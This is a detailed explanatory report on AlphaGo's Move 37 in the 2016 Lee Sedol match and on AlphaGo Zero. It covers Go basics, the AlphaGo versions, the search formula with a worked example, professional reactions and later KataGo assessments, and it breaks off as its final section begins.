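# AlphaGo's Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero's opening moves, as judged by professional Go players

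## The Go ideas and the AlphaGo versions behind the dispute

AlphaGo is a family of computer programs, built by Google's London-based artificial intelligence company DeepMind, that play the board game Go. Between October 2015 and May 2017, they beat the European champion Fan Hui, the South Korean Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, and the Chinese world number one Ke Jie. In the match against Lee, in Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo played several moves that professional commentators took for mistakes, the best known of which is Move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that DeepMind published in October 2017, learned the game without human examples, and its openings also differed from what professionals usually played.

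After losing to AlphaGo online around New Year 2017, Ke Jie said that computers had shown humans to be completely wrong about the game. The surprising moves may be evidence of that, but an odd-looking move by a strong program may also be one of several sound choices, a mistake, or a by-product of how its engineers trained and ran it. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of Go and a rough idea of how the programs worked.

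### The board, the score and komi

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Black goes first, and stones don't move once placed. According to *Names for the parts of the Go board*, a page by the Japanese Go association Nihon Ki-in, the official board has 19 vertical and 19 horizontal lines, which make 361 intersections, or points. Nine of them are marked with dots and called star points. Diagrams label the columns A to T from left to right, skipping I, and the rows 1 to 19 from the bottom, so the centre is K10 and the top right corner is T19.

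A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it, and then removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent can never fill both. Players call such a group alive.

The game ends when both players pass, and the player with the higher score wins. AlphaGo's match against Lee followed Chinese rules, which give a player one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point those stones surround. Japanese rules count surrounded points and captures instead, and usually produce the same winner. Because moving first is an advantage, White receives bonus points called komi. Komi is 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules, and the half point prevents a tie. With a komi of 7.5 and every point on the board counted for one player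 or the other, Black needs 185 points to win. That leaves White with 176, or 183.5 after komi, while a Black score of 184 would lose by half a point.

In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training AlphaGo with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin, so the reward did not favor larger wins.

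Komi also shapes openings. Japanese tournaments introduced it in stages from the 1920s and later raised it. Black had to play more ambitiously to make up for the points White received, while White could play quieter corner moves than before. A judgement about an opening move therefore applies to a particular komi, and a one-point change can reverse a close judgement.

### Lines, corners and standard moves

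Players tend to take the corners first, then the sides, then the centre, because territory near the edges takes fewer stones to enclose. In a corner, two edges of the board already serve as borders, while in the centre a player has to build the border on all four sides.

Players count lines from the nearest edge and place most opening stones on the third or fourth. A third-line stone has two empty points between it and the edge, usually too little room for an opponent to live in, so the third line is good for territory. A fourth-line stone has three, so an opponent can often live underneath it, but it gives more influence, the power that outward-facing stones have over the empty board around them. Influence helps a player attack weak groups, makes invasions riskier for the opponent, and may later enclose part of the centre. A second-line stone gains too little territory. A fifth-line stone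 is traditionally thought to leave so much space beneath it that the opponent can undercut it with a stone on the third line.

Players can count territory immediately, but they have to judge the value of influence, because it only becomes points through later play. Many of the disputes over AlphaGo's openings are basically disagreements about how much influence is worth.

In the top right corner, Q16 is a 4-4 point because it is on the fourth line from both edges. R16 is a 3-4 point and R17 is the 3-3 point. A stone on R17 holds the corner by itself but has little effect on the rest of the board. A stone on Q16 has more influence but leaves the corner open, so an opponent can enter underneath it at R17, which players call a 3-3 invasion. The invader lives in the corner with a small territory, and the owner of Q16 gets a wall facing outwards.

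An approach is a stone played from outside against an occupied corner before its owner can close the corner off. If Black has a stone on Q16, White can approach at O17. This often leads to a joseki, an established corner sequence that players think gives both sides a fair result. A textbook example continues with Black R14, White Q18, Black R17 and White L17. Black now has the corner, and White has a settled group along the top. Because White played last, Black has the initiative, or sente, and can play elsewhere. More generally, a player has the initiative when the opponent has to answer instead of choosing where to play next.

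Joseki are sequences established by consensus, and professionals revise them. The largest joseki dictionaries contain around 50,000 variations, and a professional may know a tenth of them. A sequence that is fair in isolation can be a poor choice when stones elsewhere on the board favour the opponent.

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side away from the edge, to press it toward the edge. If White has a stone on C10, on the third line of the left side, Black's shoulder hit goes to D9 or D11. White can then crawl along the third line for territory while Black builds a wall on the fourth.

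### The four versions

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 DeepMind paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes four versions of AlphaGo and rates them on one scale. In the table, GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Self-play is training in which a program learns from games against itself.

| Version | Training data | Hardware in play | Main result | Elo rating |
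|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human expert games, then self-play | 176 GPUs, many machines | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human expert games, then self-play, with larger networks | 48 TPUs, many machines | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games to start with, then self-play | 4 TPUs, one machine | 60–0 online against top professionals, around New Year 2017 | 4,858 |
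| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 4 TPUs, one machine | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |

Only differences matter on an Elo scale. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts about 87 wins in 100. Zero won 89 when DeepMind played the two against each other with two hours of thinking time a side. AlphaGo Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee, the version that played Move 37, is 1,119 points, which predicts one or two wins in a thousand games for AlphaGo Lee.

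The ratings are less reliable as a measure of the gap between the programs and human players. They come from a tournament among programs playing at five seconds a move. Silver and colleagues added the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to calibrate the scale, because ratings from self-play alone are unrealistically high.

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero in separate runs. A run of about three days, with a network of 20 blocks (a block is a small stack of layers), produced the program that beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A run of about 40 days, with a 40-block network, produced the program in the table. DeepMind's published timeline of corner sequences comes from the three-day run, so it shows how the weaker program developed.

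AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and kept some hand-made input features. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so when it played a joseki that professionals already knew, it could not have copied the sequence from them.

### Policy, value and search

AlphaGo Lee, much like AlphaGo Fan, combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, an online playing site, to predict the move a strong human had made. It picked the human's move 57.0 percent of the time on positions outside the training set. A move's policy prior is the probability the network gives it before any reading ahead. For a network trained this way, a low prior means roughly that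 strong human players would seldom choose the move.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position and returns the estimate as a single number. DeepMind first trained it on whole human games, but it memorised their results and did badly on new games. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million further positions, each from a different self-play game. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee combined the network's estimate with the results of rollouts, very fast games in which a crude move-picker plays both sides to the end. The move-picker matched expert moves only 24.2 percent of the time but needed just two microseconds per move. The version that weighted the two estimates equally won at least 95 percent of its games against other variants of the program.

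The search combines these parts. It repeatedly explores possible continuations, trying moves with a high prior first and returning more often to moves that have led to good positions, and it uses an exact formula to balance the two. The program evaluates each new position and averages the result into the scores of the moves leading up to it. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has visited most. A move with a very low prior gets few visits at first, and it can overtake the others only if the positions that follow it keep getting better evaluations.

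Silver and colleagues also used self-play to improve a policy network, which beat the imitation network in more than 80 percent of games when neither used search. But the imitation network worked better inside the search. They suggested this was because human players choose from a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more to explore. Predictions of human moves therefore still guided the search, even when it chose moves that surprised human players.

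AlphaGo Zero is simpler. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that a single network supplies both the move probabilities and the estimate of the winner, and that the program uses no rollouts. The network learned to predict the results of the program's own searches, so a low prior means that the move is rare in AlphaGo Zero's own play, regardless of how often humans play it. The prior is only a starting point for the search. When DeepMind had the network play its most probable move without search, its rating fell to 3,055, below AlphaGo Fan's.

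### Checking a surprising move afterwards

DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017 and never released the program, so analysts have to check its moves with other programs, usually open-source ones such as Leela Zero and KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which learned from self-play and surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo, an earlier open program, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. KataGo did not train on AlphaGo's games, so if it picks a move that AlphaGo played, it did not learn the move from them.

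But it learned in almost the same way, and programs trained alike may share weaknesses. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners meet this zigzag capturing sequence in their first lessons. The length of the search also matters, because after a short search a program's choice stays close to its policy prior, which gives a surprising move a low probability.

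A program's win rate is its estimate of the chance that a player wins from a position. This number means little without a comparison, so the useful figure is a move's loss, which is the win rate after the program's best move minus the win rate after the move played. If Black's win rate is 52 percent after the best move and 49 percent after the move played, the move lost three percentage points. KataGo also estimates the final margin, so it can measure the loss in points on the board too.

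The two measures can disagree, especially late in a game. A player who is far ahead can waste ten points and still have a 99 percent chance of winning, so the mistake barely changes the win rate. It does show up as a loss in points, but so does sensible caution. Suppose one move wins 95 games in 100, typically by twelve points, and a safer one wins 98 in 100, typically by two. The safer move gives up ten points but is still correct for a program that maximises its chance of winning. Very small losses are unreliable on either measure, because the estimates vary with the length of the search and from one network to another. There is no agreed threshold below which two moves count as equal.

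Professional adoption shows whether human players can make a move work with a title or prize money at stake, which no program can measure. Adoption is easiest to track for corner sequences, because they recur in thousands of games. Move 37 was played in a whole-board position that is very unlikely to recur, so at most the idea behind it could spread. Adoption can also make a move look better or worse than it is. Players copy a winner's moves before they understand them, and they may avoid a good move because its follow-ups are too hard to handle under time pressure.

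Comparing a program's moves with those of professionals is a poor substitute for testing them. In a comparison by Silver and colleagues, a 20-block network trained on human games predicted professional moves 54.3 percent of the time, while the AlphaGo Zero network of the same size did so 49.0 percent of the time. But AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within the first day of training.

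Staying in use for several years is a stricter test of an opening move than being adopted, because by then many opponents have had a reason to refute it. In 1933 a group of Japanese players led by Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen began to play for early influence in the centre, sometimes with a first stone on the centre point itself. The experiments of this *shinfuseki*, or new opening, ran for three or four years, and only some of the ideas remained in later theory. A move that disappears is not necessarily bad, since players also drop a sequence when an equally good one gives them more room to surprise an opponent. And once professionals prepare their openings with programs like KataGo, their continued use of a move partly reflects the program's evaluation.

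In this report, a move is best if strong programs, after long searches, rate it above every alternative by more than the usual variation in their estimates. If other moves are within that variation, it is one of several equally good choices, which is common in the opening, where several large points are often available at once. A move is an error if programs rate it below the best move by clearly more than that variation, and the most serious errors turn a won game into a lost one. A new move has held up if later, independently trained programs still rate it at or near the best and professionals still play it.

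An artefact is a habit that comes from the training objective, the search settings or the match conditions. The word refers to a move's origin, so it can apply to good and bad moves alike. To expose AlphaGo Zero to varied positions in self-play, Silver and colleagues had it choose each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, in proportion to the visits each candidate had received. They also mixed noise into the prior probabilities throughout the game, with a weight of one quarter. An odd corner move in a training game may therefore be due to chance, but in the games that DeepMind used to compare successive networks, the program always played its most visited move. A slack endgame move in a won position is an artefact that only reduces the winning margin, while other artefacts have led to losses.

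## Move 37 on the board and what professionals said at the time

AlphaGo Lee had already won the first game against Lee Sedol when the second began in Seoul on 10 March 2016. *AlphaGo*, a web index of the program's games, shows that AlphaGo played Black and that Lee Sedol resigned after 211 moves. Each player had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds.

Michael Redmond, an American with the top professional rank of 9-dan, commented on the game in English with Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. In a recap for the journal the next day, Redmond said he had been curious to see how AlphaGo would open with Black. He had found its openings against Fan Hui too orthodox and simple for Black, given the large komi. This time he saw fast, unconventional moves that put Lee under pressure from the start.

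### Moves 13 and 15

The game opened quietly. Black took the 4-4 point Q16 and the 3-4 point C16, and White took D4 and R4. Black then approached the lower right corner at P4, and play continued with White P3, Black O3 and White Q3. After an exchange in the lower left (Black C6, White F3), the players completed the lower right joseki with Black N4 and White R6. Black's three stones on the lower side now had no eyes and little room. Black would usually extend next to somewhere near K4 to give them a base.

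AlphaGo played J17 instead, in the middle of the upper side. Kierulf (2016), the developer of the Go software SmartGo, wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the day of the game, that professionals always extend at the bottom first. According to Shine's *AlphaGo beats South Korean Lee Sedol in 2nd match*, a news report in the Shanghai Daily, one commentator had never seen a human play this move. The report calls for some caution, though, because it also describes AlphaGo's C16 as unconventional. C16 is a 3-4 point, one of the most common places for a first stone in a corner.

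White played D10 on the left side. Black returned to the lower right with move 15 but still did not extend, instead playing Q5, a peep (a stone that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart). White had to play R5 to connect R4 and R6. Kierulf noted that players usually make this exchange much later, and never before the extension. The objection to playing it early is that it makes White solid and gives up other options Black might later have had on the right side.

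A viewer commenting on *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), a video in which Redmond and Garlock reviewed the game, suggested why the exchange could be good here. Older players had judged the peep in positions where Black had already extended. The extension makes the black group strong enough that the stone on Q5 adds little, so the exchange is a net loss. Without the extension, the group is weaker and the stone helps it more. If that is right, the traditional judgement was sound for the positions it came from but didn't cover this one, because nobody was skipping the extension.

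Moves 17 to 28 were a contact fight in the lower left. Black got the corner, and White cut off two black stones at C6 and D5. AlphaGo made the extension to K4 only after this fight, at move 29.

### The shoulder hit at P10

White added a stone at C13 on the left, and Black strengthened the upper left with E16. White then approached Black's upper right corner at R14. After Black R15, White Q14 and Black O16, White played move 36 at Q11, extending down the right side on the fourth line. White now had stones at both ends of the right side, with an open gap between R6 and Q11.

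Black answered at P10, diagonally below Q11 and one line further from the edge. The diagram shows the right half of the board three moves later, without the empty rows at the top and bottom. B and W are earlier black and white stones, odd numbers are Black's moves, and even numbers are White's. The edge of the board is just to the right of column T.

```
      K   L   M   N   O   P   Q   R   S   T
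16    .   .   .   .   B   .   B   .   .   .
15    .   .   .   .   .   .   .   B   .   .
14    .   .   .   .   .   .   W   W   .   .
13    .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
12    .   .   .   40  .   .   .   .   .   .
11    .   .   .   .   .   38  36  .   .   .
10    .   .   .   .   39  37  .   .   .   .
 9    .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
 8    .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
 7    .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
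 6    .   .   .   .   .   .   .   W   .   .
 5    .   .   .   .   .   .   B   W   .   .
 4    B   .   .   B   .   B   .   W   .   .
 3    .   .   .   .   B   W   W   .   .   .
```

The web page *Move 37* puts the stone on K10, which cannot be right. K10 is five columns from P10, and White played on K10 at move 108.

A shoulder hit on a third-line stone is common. Against a fourth-line stone, both sides build one line higher, and the defender gets three points of territory under each stone instead of two. By the usual rule of thumb, that is too much territory to give up for influence. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who watched the broadcast, wrote the next day in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) that P10 first struck him as a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side with Q10.

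By his account Redmond thought P7 would be more normal. A stone there would support Black's group in the lower right and prepare to contest the right side at R8. It would also have stayed close to Black's weak stones, which AlphaGo seemed to be leaving to their fate for the second time. (Black did get to P7 in the end, at move 69.)

Lee pushed up at P11 instead of crawling at Q10. Black extended to O10, and Lee jumped out to N12. Crawling would have let Black take P11 and shut White's stones in on the right, with a wall facing Black's positions at the top and in the centre. Regan also read the choice as Lee feeling that he had to defend towards the north. In the first detailed professional commentary, An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan professional who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, described Move 37 as a rare and intriguing shoulder hit and Lee's counter to it as "exquisite".

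After N12, Black was free to play elsewhere, and AlphaGo returned to the lower left with G4. The exchange had left two black stones, O10 and P10, above the open area between the right side and the stones on K4, N4, P4 and Q5. Black added Q10 at move 63 and P7 at move 69, and the area began to turn into territory. Kierulf credited the shoulder hit with making the earlier moves work, including K4 and the peep, and estimated that Black ended up with ten points there. He also noted that Lee used moves 64 and 70 to make his own group on the right invulnerable before fighting at the top.

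White's territory on the right shrank too, and White never got the territory that the rule of thumb warned about. Regan compared the wall Lee might have had, from Q10 down to Q7, with the one he was left with, from S10 to S7. On those four rows, the first wall has twelve empty points behind it and the second has four. Move 37 doesn't account for the whole difference, because Black pushed White back with moves as late as 183, 185 and 209, and would have got something in return for letting White build on the fourth line.

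### Reactions to the move

Redmond called P10 a very surprising move on air, and Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake. The two men were at least partly questioning whether the move had been relayed correctly, which is different from judging its quality. Regan understood Redmond to suspect a mis-transmission, and a text published by Google Arts & Culture describes one of the commentators checking his screens for an error before saying that they might be seeing an original move. Garlock's remark has since become the standard example of professionals misjudging AlphaGo, and *Move 37* attributes it to Redmond.

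In his recap the next day, Redmond said that the shoulder hit had really surprised him and that he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too. By then a DeepMind programmer had told him that the program's network gave the move a low probability, which Google later described as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. Redmond was impressed that AlphaGo could recognise patterns and also get away from them. He called the whole game exquisite.

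Lee took unusually long to reply. Regan counted more than 15 of the 95 minutes Lee had left, while reporters at the venue reported nearly 15. They also described Lee leaving the room after the stone appeared, and one commentator guessed that he had gone to wash his face. But in the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017), Lee is already away on a break and discovers the move when he comes back. If the film has the order right, part of the delay passed before Lee had seen the stone, and the long pause is weaker evidence of shock than it is usually taken to be.

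Fan Hui was also in the building. He told a reporter after the game that he had first found the move rather odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he said, and he kept calling it beautiful. Fan had spent the five months after his own defeat by AlphaGo advising DeepMind and playing against the program, so he was not a neutral observer, but he also had more experience than any other professional of how its odd moves tended to turn out.

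It is less clear how the Chinese professionals who were watching reacted. During the game, in emeraldemon's thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* on the Go forum Life in 19x19, a poster called Shenoute had seen comments about a move that made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh. They had reportedly put it at the level of a 4-dan or 5-dan professional, well below their own. Shenoute asked whether this was the shoulder hit, and nobody in the thread could confirm it. The story may well be true, but it is second-hand and may concern another move.

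In the same discussion, Robert Jasiek, an amateur player, made an early argument that P10 was less strange than it looked. He thought Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese 9-dan famous for building in the centre, would approve of it. Takemiya had played sixth-line moves that gave his opponents territory on the fourth line. Those moves suggest that professionals already made exceptions to the rule about fourth-line territory, and that a player with Takemiya's taste might have considered P10. But Takemiya played them when he was building a huge centre, so they don't make Move 37 a known move.

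Lee did not single out Move 37 at the press conference. According to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), he said he was speechless, called the game a very clear loss, and said he had never felt he was leading. Motherboard quotes him as saying that AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game and that none of its moves had seemed unreasonable to him. He praised the move in the documentary, calling it "really creative and beautiful" and saying that AlphaGo was surely creative.

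Li Zhe, a Chinese 6-dan professional, wrote a series of essays during the match, which wineandgolover shared in English translation in *The Game That Changed the World*. Li thought that nobody would have done better than Lee in the first two games. He wrote that AlphaGo had played many moves outside human experience that a lot of professionals did not understand, and that behind them he had begun to see a world hidden in Go for thousands of years. He was writing about the match in general, and P10 was only one of the moves that needed explaining.

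Commentators changed their minds partly because AlphaGo won. Shine reports that they first took several of its moves for errors and thought Lee slightly ahead until the middle of the game. When AlphaGo won, they decided that the moves must have been intentional. But a program can win despite a poor move, so the victory is weak evidence that any single move was good. A later analysis that did not depend on the result supports Move 37 more directly. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from the game-review service AI Sensei, KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played Move 37 (P10).

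### Which move decided the game

Myungwan Kim, a Korean 9-dan who commented for the American Go Association, considered D14, move 81 of the game, the move to watch. Lee had just invaded the top at G17, close to the stone AlphaGo had placed there with move 13. Instead of answering directly, AlphaGo played D14, a shoulder hit on Lee's stone at C13. This time the target was an ordinary third-line stone, and the move affected both the left side and the top. AlphaGo had connected D14 to a stone at E12 by move 89, and it occupied three of the four points next to G17 by move 99.

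Two viewers of *AlphaGo to Zero* recalled what Kim had said at the time. One of them, decidrophob, remembered him saying that if AlphaGo knew D14 worked, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance. The other remembered that if D14 was a good move, the program was stronger than Kim was. These are recollections from four years later and the wording differs, but in both Kim is reserving judgement on the move while seeing what it would imply. At around move 150, according to Shenoute in emeraldemon's thread, Kim still could not find a mistake by Lee, except perhaps that he had not started a ko at the top. (A ko is a fight in which the players take turns recapturing the same point, with other threats in between.)

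Lee's own first regret was about the lower left, where Black had reinforced two stones that White had cut off earlier, and a fight developed across the lower side. By decidrophob's account, Lee said in the post-game analysis that he should have played F4 at move 48 instead of E5. Takao Shinji, a Japanese 9-dan, had thought during the game that the sequence played was clearly good for White, who secured the stones at the bottom, and he found it hard to see what AlphaGo was trying to do. To human players, Black seemed to have created a heavy group, one that is awkward to defend and too big to give up, and to have got almost nothing for it. Redmond later explained that these stones let Black squeeze White from the centre. The disagreement over P10 was much the same, because there too Black gave up something countable for stones facing the middle of the board.

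An Younggil thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. The moves he called brilliant were 151, 157 and 159, at O14, O12 and M13. All three are within two lines of N12, where Lee had jumped into the centre after the shoulder hit. So the fight that An admired most took place in an area that moves 37 to 40 had opened up more than a hundred moves earlier. This is a reason to think that move 37 mattered, but it is far from proof that the move won the game.

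Other professionals attributed the loss to Lee's play. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, but then made a few slack moves, after which AlphaGo built up an advantage almost unnoticed. He also found it unlike Lee to take territory early and leave the initiative to his opponent. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan quoted in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), thought Lee had played safe and then lost through mistakes in overtime. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that AlphaGo had outclassed Lee in the centre during the middle game, but the final margin was only a few points. Lee was in his last overtime period by then, and AlphaGo was in its first.

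An account from DeepMind's side, published by Google Arts & Culture, describes Move 37 as decisive and uses it to argue that an original move is truly creative only if it is also effective. In their comments in the days after the game, none of the professionals called the move decisive. An described a lead that kept changing hands, which is hard to reconcile with a game decided at move 37, and so are Redmond's and Yoo's explanations.

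DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midway point, when the commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. The game lasted 211 moves, so that point came well after the shoulder hit and closer to D14. This was the program's own estimate, which nobody outside DeepMind could check in March 2016. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) announced a fuller account that September, written by Fan Hui with Gu Li and another Chinese 9-dan, Zhou Ruiyang. The account covers all five games and includes AlphaGo's assessments during play. Gu Li, who according to the forum rumour had laughed at AlphaGo during game 2, had by then spent part of the year studying its moves.

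## How AlphaGo came to choose Move 37, and how later programs rate it

### The 1 in 10,000 figure

Shortly after the match, Google put the chance that a human would play Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. In the blog post *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) traces this prediction to the AlphaGo policy network that DeepMind trained to imitate human players.

Most of those players were strong amateurs, weaker than Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Fan's policy network on 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server. More than a third were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. DeepMind trained a larger network for AlphaGo Lee, and for longer, but on the same task. The figure is therefore an estimate of how often players of roughly this kind would choose P10 in that position. Lee or Redmond might have been more or less likely to choose it.

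Nobody can check the estimate of 1 in 10,000 directly, because the position came up only once. Black had about 325 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would play P10 about 30 times more often than the network predicted. Players would still make moves this unlikely over many games. If each of the 29.4 million positions in the KGS data had offered one move with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, the players would have chosen such a move about 2,900 times. Lee played one himself in game 4, move 78, for which Google gave the same figure.

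The policy network only guided AlphaGo's search, so the figure is also not the chance that AlphaGo would play P10. In the search, a low prior counts against a move, so AlphaGo chose P10 despite its low prior, not because humans would avoid it.

Fan Hui repeats the figure in a text published by Google Arts & Culture, and adds that human tradition and teaching do not influence AlphaGo's decisions. That is a fair description of AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Lee had learned from human games which moves to consider first, and it chose P10 despite that training.

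### The search rule

AlphaGo's search consists of many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a sequence of moves until it reaches the edge of what the search has explored, where the program evaluates the position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
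- U is a bonus for moves that the search has not examined much.
- P is the move's policy prior.
- N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position.
- n is the number of times it has tried this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo Fan used c = 5.

The win rate is (Q + 1) / 2, so a Q of 0 is an even game and a Q of 0.1 is a 55 percent chance of winning. AlphaGo Fan resigned when its best move had a Q below −0.8, which is a win rate below 10 percent.

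When the search tries a move, n goes up and the move's bonus shrinks. When it tries other moves, only N goes up, and the bonus slowly grows. If the search ran for long enough, it would therefore try every legal move with a prior above zero, but the program may run out of time before it tries a move with a tiny prior.

Silver and colleagues give the rule in this form for AlphaGo Zero. They describe it as almost identical to AlphaGo Fan's, which AlphaGo Lee largely shared. But AlphaGo Fan measured visits by counting rollouts, and its Q included the rollouts' results. It added a new position to the search tree only after about 40 visits, whereas AlphaGo Zero adds one on the first visit. AlphaGo Fan also rescaled the policy network's probabilities with a setting called a softmax temperature, which was 0.67. A temperature below 1 normally makes unlikely moves even less likely, so the P that the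 search used for Move 37 may not have been exactly 1 in 10,000.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example do not come from the game. Take a move with P = 0.0001 that the search has not tried yet, so n = 0, and let c = 5. The move's bonus then depends only on how long the search has been running.

| Simulations so far (N) | Bonus (U) | The same bonus as a difference in win rate |
|---|---|---|
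| 1,600 | 0.02 | 1 percentage point |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 25 points |

In its self-play games, AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move and ran 1,600 simulations in that time. At that speed, it could run about 240,000 simulations in a minute.

Suppose another move has a prior of 0.4 and a Q of 0.06, which is a win rate of 53 percent, and has received nearly all the visits so far. After 1,600 simulations, this leading move scores 0.11, the sum of its Q and a bonus of 0.05. The unlikely move, still untried, has a Q of 0 and a bonus of 0.02, so the search does not try it. The two scores meet at about 22,000 simulations, when both are 0.074, and the search then tries the unlikely move for the first time.

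If the resulting position is bad, Q falls and the search goes back to the favourite for a long while. But if the evaluations after the unlikely move average 0.16, a win rate of 58 percent, that average is higher than the favourite's total score. The search then keeps returning to the unlikely move even after its bonus has shrunk to almost nothing. By about 43,000 simulations, the unlikely move has more visits than the favourite, and the program will play it.

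If the program had stopped at 30,000 simulations, it would have played the favourite, even though the new move already had the higher Q. To guard against this, AlphaGo Fan kept searching when the most visited move was not the one with the highest Q. It also searched during the opponent's turn and kept the relevant part of the tree from one move to the next. If AlphaGo Lee did the same, it may have started examining P10 before Lee played Q11.

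A real search divides its visits among many candidates, so the actual numbers for Move 37 would differ. In the example, though, a lead of five percentage points is enough to overcome a low prior, because the search runs long enough to detect it. Move 37 therefore didn't need a very high value, contrary to a common inference that Bailey (2017) makes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*.

### Where the good evaluation came from

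The policy network assigned P10 a very low probability, so AlphaGo must have chosen the move because of its Q value. Bailey credits the value network for this, because the rollouts used a move-picker trained on human games. His conclusion is plausible, but the argument for it is weak because the rollouts begin after P10 is played. The move-picker only has to continue from there, and it can win from a position it would never have reached by itself.

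The way DeepMind trained the value network is a better reason to credit it. In each training game for AlphaGo Fan, the human-imitating policy played up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and a stronger policy finished the game. DeepMind kept only the position right after the random move and the game's final result. The value network therefore learned from millions of positions that followed random, often senseless moves, and it could evaluate an odd position without having to predict the move that led to it.

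For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind now trained on the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. It repeated the process several times, with each round building on the one before. The version that played Lee had therefore learned the value of a position when AlphaGo played both sides, which may differ from its value between two humans.

Bailey concludes that Move 37 was not inevitable. A program from a different training run might never have learned that such moves are good, and even the same program could have chosen differently if given the same position again. Bailey wrongly counts the selection of moves inside the search tree as a source of chance, since the rule always takes the move with the highest Q + U. Chance does enter through the rollouts, the random rotation or reflection of the board before each network evaluation, and the order in which parallel processes finish. These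 effects are small and would change the final choice only if two moves were close, but several were, according to later analysis.

### KataGo's assessment

In AI Sensei's 2019 review, KataGo would also have played AlphaGo Lee's shoulder hit at P10, but only after one exchange (a move and its answer).

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, reports that a recent KataGo network gives P10 a prior of about 25 percent before any search. He says the evaluation of the position hardly changes when Black plays there, or over the next two or three moves. In his assessment, Lee's push at P11 was a fine reply, and both players had other options of about the same quality.

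Another amateur, also relying on KataGo's scores, describes P10 as very good but not the best move, and P11 as the best answer to it. This is compatible with Wu's account if the margins are small, but none of these verdicts includes the number of points lost, which would show how small they are. Still, all of them rate P10 as the best move or close to it in a position with several sound moves, which makes Move 37 one of several about equally good choices.

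AlphaGo Lee's prior of 1 in 10,000 and KataGo's prior of 1 in 4 measure different things. AlphaGo Lee's prior predicted what human players would do. KataGo's network learned from KataGo's own searches, so its prior predicts which move KataGo will choose after searching. A shoulder hit on the fifth line can be rare among humans and routine for a strong program, in which case both priors would be accurate.

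The difference strongly affects the search, though. With a prior of 0.25, the bonus in the formula is 2,500 times larger than in the worked example, so the search would try the move within its first few simulations. AlphaGo Lee's search had to find P10 even though its policy network gave the move a very low prior.

Wu doubts that anyone can explain in words why the move is good, because it depends on which of the resulting positions a player prefers. Professionals have had some success explaining similar judgements. One viewer, decidrophob, had shared Takao's doubts about Black's cut-off stones in the lower left, and was most convinced by Redmond's explanation in *AlphaGo to Zero* that they helped to squeeze White from the centre. But Redmond could give this explanation because he already knew that strong programs liked Black's position, and it would have been much harder to reach that judgement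 from the explanation alone.

### Did the move win the game?

In *From games to biology and beyond*, published on the match's tenth anniversary in March 2026, Demis Hassabis called Move 37 decisive. He wrote that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and he took this as a sign of incredible foresight.

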